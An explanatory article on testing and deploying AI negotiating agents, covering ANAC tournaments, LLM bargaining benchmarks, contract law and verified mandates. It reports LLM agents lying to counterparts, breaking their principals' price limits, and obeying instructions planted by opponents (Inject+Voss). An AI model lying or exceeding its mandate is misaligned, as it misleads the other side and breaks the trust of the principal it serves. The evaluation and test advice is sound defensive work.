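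In the main league of 2022, 19 agents had 60 seconds for each negotiation, and both sides scored zero if they failed to agree. A program generated a new domain for each one, with 4 to 10 issues and roughly 200 to 10,000 possible deals. Every agent met every other agent 50 times, and then the tournament ran again with the two utility functions swapped. Agents could save data about an opponent and use it in later negotiations with that opponent. Renting, one of the organisers, later reran the contest and found that all four of the highest-scoring agents did this. With their saved data erased after every negotiation, one of the four fell from third place to seventeenth.

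Winning agents otherwise have little in common. In the main league of 2025, an agent negotiated with several opponents in turn, and its score depended on the combination of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter bargained with several employers over salary and office days, and only the best deal counted. Two agents tied for first. One searched a tree of possible future deals, while the other ignored future deals and used reinforcement learning to set the pace of a time-based concession curve.

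ANAC also has a supply chain league, in which agents run factories and compete for profit. The winners in 2024 and 2025 relied more on rules written for that market than on elaborate opponent models. One of the 2025 winners set its minimum prices to cover expected production and storage costs. In the simpler of the league's two tracks, the 2024 winner narrowly outscored every new entry in 2025.

Language models entered the competition through a league in which agents negotiate with people. For 2026, ANAC's *Call for Submissions* allowed entrants to write a program, combine existing parts in the BOA architecture or modify a language model's prompts. The organisers could also use language models to imitate people in a first qualifying round, before recruiting people online. According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* page, the main league that year rewarded agents for deceiving their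 opponents as well as for the deals they made. For 2027, ANAC (2026) has announced a league in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team against a third party.

### What to measure

Most measures use both sides' utility functions to compare the outcome with the deals that were possible. Here are the scores for four outcomes of the repair contract, in money:

| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Joint gain | Distance from Pareto frontier | Distance from Nash solution |
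|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow at 80 | 20 | 40 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Fast at 115 | 15 | 60 | 0 | 21.2 |
| Fast at 135 | −5 | 60 | 0 | 49.5 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The Pareto frontier is the set of efficient deals, which here are the fast ones. The tester plots the buyer's gain against the seller's and measures the straight-line distance between two outcomes. A slow repair at 80 gives each side a gain of 20 and the Nash solution gives each side 30, so the distance between them is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1.

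A fast repair at 115 is efficient but leaves the buyer worse off than a slow one at 80. A fast repair at 135 has the highest possible joint gain even though it breaks the buyer's limit, so the tester has to count limit violations separately. If the principal will deal with the same people again, the impression the agent leaves on them also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues scored this in the MIT competition.

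The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect, but an agent can reach 100% by accepting every offer. In *TERMS-Bench*, 13 language models negotiated prices with a simulated opponent. When a deal was possible, 12 of them reached one at least 95% of the time, yet their average share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate, 99.9%, and the lowest share of the twelve. A formula that conceded 30% of its remaining room with each offer reached just as many deals and got 39% of the surplus. Where no deal is possible, every agreement is a mistake, so a tester should report those cases separately.

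Because a program chose the simulated opponent's prices and decisions, the researchers could calculate the best achievable result and study why agents fell short of it. They first gave each model the correct probabilities for the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude, and then the true values. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved even with the true values, so its main problem was acting on information. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the probabilities but closed the whole gap once it had the true values, which suggests it struggled to decide under uncertainty.

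### One tournament, several winners

Renting's rerun of the 2022 league covered 427,500 negotiations. These are the results for five of the 19 agents, with utilities between 0 and 1 for each side:

| Agent | Own utility | Joint utility | Distance from Pareto frontier | Distance from Nash solution | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.739 | 1.435 | 0.113 | 0.275 | 89.1% |
| RGAgent | 0.707 | 1.457 | 0.111 | 0.246 | 88.6% |
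| Agent007 | 0.660 | 1.511 | 0.036 | 0.280 | 99.0% |
| MiCROAgent | 0.640 | 1.155 | 0.291 | 0.451 | 70.9% |
| AgentFish | 0.590 | 1.501 | 0.033 | 0.300 | 99.7% |

ChargingBoul ranked first on its own utility, Agent007 on joint utility, and RGAgent on closeness to the Nash solution. AgentFish came closest to the Pareto frontier and reached the most agreements, but it finished sixteenth on its own utility because it conceded so much; its opponents averaged a utility of 0.911.

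The average distance from the Pareto frontier mostly reflects impasses in these results. An impasse is about 1 away from the frontier, and MiCROAgent's average distance of 0.291 matches its 29.1% impasse rate, so the deals it did make must have been close to efficient. Calculating the distance for agreements alone would measure how good an agent's deals are.

An agent's average utility also depends on which other agents entered. Renting calculated the ranking for all 524,268 possible groups of two or more of the 19 agents. ChargingBoul came first in about 68% of the groups that included it. Every agent came first in some groups, even SmartAgent, which came last in the full tournament. In the official contest, DreamTeam109Agent had beaten ChargingBoul by 0.7247 to 0.7238. In the longer rerun, which included a repaired version of an agent with bugs, ChargingBoul came first and DreamTeam109Agent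 third.

Some agents beat each other in a circle. Each row of this table gives an agent's average utility against the opponent named at the top:

| | ChargingBoul | DreamTeam109Agent | GEAAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | – | 0.705 | 0.785 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.797 | – | 0.739 |
| GEAAgent | 0.630 | 0.758 | – |

In one-on-one negotiations, DreamTeam109Agent earned more than ChargingBoul, ChargingBoul earned more than GEAAgent, and GEAAgent earned more than DreamTeam109Agent. No ranking of the three can agree with all three results. In a tournament with only these agents, DreamTeam109Agent would win with an average of 0.768, ahead of ChargingBoul with 0.745.

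Results also depend on the kind of domain. DreamTeam109Agent came first in domains where the two sides' interests conflicted most and seventh in those where they conflicted least. The agreement rate across all agents was 68% in the high-conflict domains and 93% in the low-conflict ones, so a tester can't compare agreement rates from different sets of domains.

### Choosing an agent as a game

A tournament average weights every opponent equally, but few principals would choose an agent that had done badly. Empirical game theory accounts for this by treating the choice of agent as a game. Each of two principals picks one of the 19 agents and receives the average utility it earned against the other principal's pick. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither principal can improve on by switching alone.

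Suppose both principals start with ChargingBoul and earn 0.809 each. If one switches to MiCROAgent, it earns 0.822 and the other's earnings fall to 0.764. The other would earn 0.820 with MiCROAgent, so it switches too. After that, neither can earn more by switching to any of the other agents.

MiCROAgent sorts all possible deals by its own utility, proposes the best one and moves one place down the list whenever the opponent makes a new offer. In Renting's data it earned more than its opponent in all 18 pairings, but it came tenth in the tournament because many of its negotiations failed. Against one stubborn agent it earned 0.104 and its opponent 0.085. It does well in the equilibrium because two copies of it concede to each other step by step.

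An equilibrium can also be used to score the other agents. An agent's regret is how much a principal loses by using it instead of the best choice when the other principal keeps to the equilibrium. Against MiCROAgent, the best choice earned 0.820. ChargingBoul earned 0.764, so its regret is 0.056, while ProcrastinAgent earned only 0.085, so its regret is 0.735.

This method has its own weaknesses. It assumes that principals know the whole table of results and choose rationally, and adding one new agent can change the equilibrium. There can also be several equilibria. In this game, another equilibrium is for both principals to use SuperAgent, which gives them only 0.767 each. Renting concludes that there is probably no single best measure for negotiating agents.

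*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models. The agents divided a set of items that each side valued differently. Principals in the estimated game could choose a simple heuristic, a policy trained by reinforcement learning or one of nine language model variants. The paper's benchmark covers only agents that a principal could pick, whereas Liang and Xu's was the equilibrium of perfectly rational bargainers.

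Smithline and colleagues judged the agents at the equilibria by regret, total value and envy, which arises when one side would rather have the other's share. Because each payoff is estimated from a limited number of negotiations, they measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes.

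Newer models have replaced all of these, but the result with Tough is a good reason for any test to include an opponent that does not concede, because models that negotiate only with other agreeable models may never face one.

### Business students and language models

A principal deciding whether to delegate also needs to know how an agent compares with a person. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested language models on cases from a negotiation course for MBA students at an American business school. They collected 167 sessions with students and more than 25,000 transcripts of models negotiating with each other. They started with 326 models and screened out those that failed to leave when no deal was possible or couldn't complete a sample case within their limits, which left 13.

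In the first comparison, pairs of students negotiated a job offer with several issues, and so did pairs of identical models. Some models also received an added reasoning structure. On each turn, it had the model track what both sides seemed to want, then set a goal and tactics for the round. The 23 pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the possible joint gain. These are the results for six of the models:

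| Model | Joint gain, model alone (%) | Joint gain, with added structure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| Grok 3 | 85.4 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 86.0 |

Without the structure, the last three did significantly worse than the students, but with it none of the 13 models did. The structure helped weaker models most, probably because the strongest ones already reason this way. But in cases with several issues, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculation accuracy from 80.0% to 56.8%, perhaps because the model had more text to keep track of.

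Students then negotiated with GPT-5. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus in a balanced sample of 68 deals over the price of a property, but it was always the buyer, so the experiment can't separate its skill from any advantage of that role. In a job negotiation with seven issues, students played both roles and had just received coaching on this type of case. Students took 53.8% of the surplus over 40 deals, which was not significantly different from an even split. GPT-5 had the added structure in all of these negotiations. It was clearly competitive with trained students in a short written negotiation, but the study didn't include professional negotiators.

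To rank the models, the researchers paired different ones with each other and fitted a formula to the difference d between their surplus shares:

d = g(θᵢ − θⱼ + first-speaker effect + role effect) + noise

Here θ is a model's skill and g is an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The formula sensibly adjusts for who speaks first and who has the better role, but it gives each model a single skill value, so it can't represent a circle like the one in the 2022 competition.

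Models with good results differed widely in how often they lied. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro both created significantly more joint gain than the students, but Grok 4's lie rate was 11.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's was 39.9%. Lying also depended on the case. When o4-mini negotiated only a price, its lie rate was 46.8%, compared with 6.4% when it negotiated several issues. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid final contract only 68.3% of the time, often because it added an explanation to otherwise correct terms. That fault is easy to fix in software, but a firm that cares about its reputation might reject a model for its lie rate alone.

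### A test procedure for an LLM agent

Before testing the agent, the firm should write a set of scenarios with utility functions and limits for both sides, and decide what result would be good enough on each measure. It should test the whole system it plans to use, including the prompt and any checks in code.

1. *Have the agent play both roles.* Qwen3-Max bought well and sold badly in Liang and Xu's study, and a test of one role would have missed this. Even a firm that only buys can learn from swapping the roles, because the swap shows whether a good result came from the agent or from a scenario that favoured buyers.

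2. *Use several kinds of opponent.* The set should include a formula that concedes early, one that concedes late, a program that never moves and models from other companies. At least one of them should be stronger than the agent. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and 30 models, reports that more capable agents extract more from weaker ones. Some opponents should also lie, press for private information or hide instructions in their messages.

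3. *Include copies of the agent.* Two copies together always get 100% of the surplus they create, so their average share over both roles is 50% however tough or soft they are. This test measures other things: how much joint gain the agents find, how often they fail to agree and whether one role has an advantage.

4. *Include cases with no possible deal.* They made up a third of the negotiations in *TERMS-Bench*. Some should be close calls, such as a repair that costs the seller 102 when the buyer will pay at most 100. The firm should count offers beyond the limit as well as bad deals. Qwen3.6-Plus broke a hard rule, such as its own price limit, in about 37 of 1,800 negotiations in *TERMS-Bench*, but it reached an agreement in only one of the 600 cases where none was possible.

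5. *Repeat the runs.* An agent that breaks its limit 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 negotiations without doing so, and a 5% chance of getting through 300. Surplus shares also vary a lot. The margins of error in *TERMS-Bench* imply a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points between negotiations, so an average over 100 of them has a margin of error of about 5 points.

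6. *Test again after every model update.* A newer model can bargain worse. Claude Opus 4.7 got 66.0% of the surplus in *TERMS-Bench*, compared with 69.4% for Opus 4.6. With separate scenarios for each version, a firm would need more than 400 negotiations per version for a difference of this size to exceed the margin of error. Using the same scenarios for both versions removes some of the chance variation. The firm should also add new scenarios each time, in case its builders have tuned the prompt to the old ones, and keep the old version in use until the new one has passed.

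## Making the agreement binding

Suppose the buyer's agent gets the seller to accept 80 for a slow repair. If either side can withdraw without penalty, that acceptance commits neither of them. The seller can treat 80 as a minimum while it looks for a better customer, and the buyer can keep calling other shops. The classical models don't work under these conditions. In Rubinstein's model, the seller accepts an offer because it is worth as much as waiting for the next round, and it can't make that comparison if the buyer may still back out.

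Most designers of classical agents therefore assumed that contracts were binding. In Smith's contract net, however, a manager could cancel a task that a contractor had half finished. This worked only because the computers shared a goal, so the contractor had no separate interests that a cancellation could harm.

### Leaving for a fixed price

Full commitment prevents an agent from accepting a better offer that arrives later. Suppose the seller, whose cost is 60, has agreed to 80 and then receives a bid of 105 for the same slot. If the contract is binding, the seller must turn down the bid and gains 20 instead of 45.

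The parties could have written a contract that covered this event, for example by letting the price rise if another customer bid more. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, explain why such contracts are often impractical. Principals can't foresee every event, and the number of combinations of events to cover grows very quickly. Sometimes only one side can observe the event. In this example, the buyer would have only the seller's word that somebody bid 105.

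Their alternative is a levelled commitment contract, which lets either party leave at any time, for any reason, by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. A penalty of zero means no commitment, and a very high one amounts to full commitment. In the example, each party would gain 20 from the repair. The seller would gain 45 minus the penalty by leaving, so it should leave if the penalty is below 25. With a penalty of 22, the seller ends up with 23 and the buyer with 22, even if the buyer finds no other shop, so both do better than they would have from the repair. If the penalty were only 2, the seller would leave for a bid of 85, which would gain it 3 more than the repair but leave the buyer 18 worse off.

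A strategic seller may stay in a contract even when it would gain by leaving. Suppose the penalty is 20 and the buyer decides after the seller. Leaving gains the seller 25. If the seller stays and the buyer then leaves, the seller collects the penalty and can still take the bid of 105, for a gain of 65. Staying is therefore better if the seller thinks the chance that the buyer will leave is above about 38%. When both sides want to get out, each may wait for the other to leave first, and they may end up keeping a contract that neither wants.

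Sandholm and Lesser prove that levelled commitment can still raise both sides' expected gains and can make a deal possible when a fully binding one is not. Suppose the parties have to book the slot today. Tomorrow there is an even chance that another customer will offer the seller 105 and, independently, an even chance that another shop will offer the buyer a slow repair for 62. Without a contract, the seller expects to gain 22.5 and the buyer 19, so the seller would want at least 82.5 for a fully binding contract, but the buyer would pay at most 81.

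Now suppose they agree on 82, with a penalty of 8 that cancels out if both leave. Each side then does best to leave if its outside offer arrives, even allowing for the chance that the other will leave too. The seller's expected gain is 28 and the buyer's is 23.5.

A fixed penalty also caps the cost of an agent's mistakes. If the buyer's agent wrongly agreed to pay 200 for the slow repair, the buyer would lose 100 under full commitment but only 22 if it could withdraw by paying a penalty of that amount.

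The penalty is itself a promise, so somebody has to make the leaving party pay. A marketplace can do this by holding deposits from both sides. Software can also enforce the main agreement if it can tell what the agents promised. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models have up to eight turns to negotiate a contract before playing a game. In one version, the system turns the agreement into a structured contract that a program can read. In another, it keeps the whole conversation, and a separate model judges before each move whether the agreement covers that move. The judge can handle terms that nobody put into a structured field, but the players then depend on its interpretation. Firms without such a system depend on the courts to enforce their agreements.

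### Contracts that no person has read

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 allows software to make contracts. Under Maine's version, in the *Maine Revised Statutes*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that 49 states have adopted the act. The act's drafters reasoned that people supply the intention a contract requires when they program and use the machine.

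That reasoning fits a classical agent well, because somebody chose its limit and its concession curve. It is less clear how far it covers a language model told only to get a good deal. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, cites the legal scholar L. H. Scholz's argument that vague instructions to an algorithm may not show enough intention to support a contract. This argument is harder to raise if the principal has stated the goods, the price range and the agent's authority in writing.

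The act also lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software cancel the deal, if the software gave no chance to correct the mistake. The person has to report the error promptly and return what they received, without having benefited from it. A principal whose own agent made the mistake can't use this rule and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It is a template that takes effect only where a country enacts it. It explicitly covers systems that don't behave deterministically. Under the model law, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result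 was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own.

Under an optional article, one side cannot rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the first side knew or should have known this. Suppose the buyer's agent accepts 1,050 for a fast repair that the seller had been offering at 105. The seller should realise that something has gone wrong, so the buyer could probably escape the contract. If the agent instead accepts 135 when its private limit is 130, the seller has no reason to suspect an error, and the buyer is probably bound. LLM agents have exceeded their limits like this in experiments, so the article is a poor substitute for a check in code.

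The article might protect a principal whose agent followed a hidden instruction, as opponents of Inject+Voss did in the MIT competition. The guide lists third-party interference as a cause of unexpected actions, and a seller that planted the instruction could hardly claim that it did not expect the result. But the parties can agree to exclude the article, so a firm should read a marketplace's terms before its agent joins.

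These rules leave much of the detail to contracts between the parties. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for businesses, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

### Promises made by chatbots

Courts and tribunals have begun to hold operators responsible for chatbot statements they didn't intend. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. In Germany, a medical practice's chatbot falsely described two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.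 The court allowed an appeal against its ruling. California legislated against a similar defence in 2025, so a defendant there that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

In a Chinese case that seems to point the other way, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in January 2026 that a promise made by an AI app did not bind its developer. A user had asked the app about a university, and the app invented a campus. It then offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that the user sue in that court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, notes that neither side appealed.

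The cases conflict less than they appear to. According to Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou court found that the developer had not authorised the app to express intent on its behalf. A repair shop that deploys an agent to quote prices has given that authorisation, so it could not easily use this defence if the agent promised a fast repair at 100. But the Canadian and German cases concerned misleading information, and none of the three involved an agent that a firm had sent to negotiate, so it is still largely uncertain how courts will treat a negotiated bargain that goes wrong.

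### When a person signs

Since a firm may be bound by whatever its agent accepts, it has to decide which contracts the agent may conclude. Walmart started with contracts that its staff had little time to negotiate. In a 2022 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Remko Van Hoek and others, including a Walmart executive, described a pilot in Canada with software from Pactum. The software negotiated with 89 suppliers of things that Walmart uses itself, such as shop equipment, rather than resells. It reached agreement with 64% of them, compared with a target of 20%, and saved an average of 1.5%.

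Without a comparison group, the pilot doesn't show how well Walmart's own buyers would have done. But many of these suppliers would otherwise have stayed on standard terms, so even a mediocre negotiator could have improved on those terms. A mistake with one supplier of shopping trolleys would have cost Walmart little. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI negotiators at scale to conclude binding contracts, and that rules for governing the agents still lagged behind their use.

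The authority an agent needs depends on its job. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes a framework by Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch in which AI can bargain for someone, coach a negotiator, support a team or mediate. An agent that bargains alone is of little use unless it can commit the person it represents to a deal, but a coach never needs that authority.

A firm can also set authority by price. The buyer in the repair contract might let its agent pay up to 110 for a fast repair, require a manager's approval between 110 and 130, and block anything higher. The agent should ask the manager only if the answer is likely to be worth more than the delay costs. If approval takes a day and each day without the machine costs the buyer 4, the agent shouldn't ask about a difference of 2.

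The seller can't see these internal thresholds, so an acceptance at 120 might bind the buyer even if no manager approved it. The buyer's agent should mark such an acceptance as provisional before sending it. The buyer can then shop around for a day at no charge while the seller holds the slot, so a careful seller will limit the time for approval or charge for it.

### What a verified mandate proves

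A mandate states in writing what an agent may do, in a form that software can enforce. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, has users sign one mandate for what they intend to buy and another for the contents of the cart, separately from the payment. If the other side can verify the mandate, it doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim to have authority.

Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, uses a mathematical model to study what such verification can achieve. The seller's mandate promises to leave the buyer a share η of the item's value, as the seller's agent estimates it. The buyer's mandate demands a share σ of the value, as the buyer's agent estimates it. If mS and mB are the two estimates, they can trade only if

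(1 − η)·mS ≤ (1 − σ)·mB

Suppose both mandates set the share at 25%. The buyer's agent values a fast repair at 130, so it will pay at most 97.50. The seller's agent estimates that the repair is worth 140 to the buyer, so its rule gives a price of 105. The deal fails even though both agents honestly follow the same rule. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not help, because the agents disagree about what the repair is worth to the buyer.

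Xie distinguishes four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence about | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate | What the principal authorised | Wishes the principal never wrote down |
| The data | Which declared kinds of data the agent used or excluded | Whether the data were accurate |
| The execution | That the promised rule produced this offer | Whether the rule is fair |
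| The outcome | That later feedback belongs to this transaction | What the item was truly worth |

Proof that the seller's agent had a high estimate can hurt the buyer by justifying a higher price, while proof that the agent followed a restrained pricing rule protects the buyer from being overcharged. Verification can also reveal too much if the buyer has to show its limit. Xie suggests that a protocol could compare an offer with a limit the buyer committed to in advance, without disclosing the limit.

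In one numerical example, verification makes both principals less demanding. The seller restrains its prices instead of pricing freely, and the buyer demands 5% of the value instead of 25%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099, so it would pay up to 0.245 for the verification system. But the result is fragile. Being strict costs the buyer 0.223 in configuration work and wrongly rejected deals, and if the other numbers stay the same, the buyer changes its mandate only when this cost is between about 0.220 and 0.228. Experiments would be needed to find out how often verification has this effect.

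### Duties to the other side

An agent can stay within its mandate and still treat the other side badly. Anthropic consulted law firms about this problem, which Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes as how a machine can be loyal to its client without mistreating the other side. According to 凤凰网, the company is working on norms for negotiations between models, including how often an agent should consult its user. It is also considering how suspicious an agent should be of an AI opponent, since it wants agents to be sceptical but not paranoid.

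The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers offer some guidance. They forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but they don't require the lawyer to leave the other side an even share of the surplus. The official comment adds that statements about what a party would accept, or how much it values the deal, usually don't count as material facts. By this standard, Liu and colleagues' trained buyer could probably write "I can go no higher" when it could pay more, but o4-mini could not invent a rival offer.

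Honesty also helps keep the agreement binding. In common-law countries, a party can usually cancel a contract if a material false statement led it to agree. If the seller's agent invents a rival customer to get 120 for the fast repair, the buyer may be able to undo the deal. A log of the agents' messages would make the lie easy to prove.

A duty to reach a fair outcome is harder to combine with loyalty to the user. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, for example, some agents settled for worse books. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has explored having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. The document could state how much, if anything, the agent may give up for the other side's benefit.
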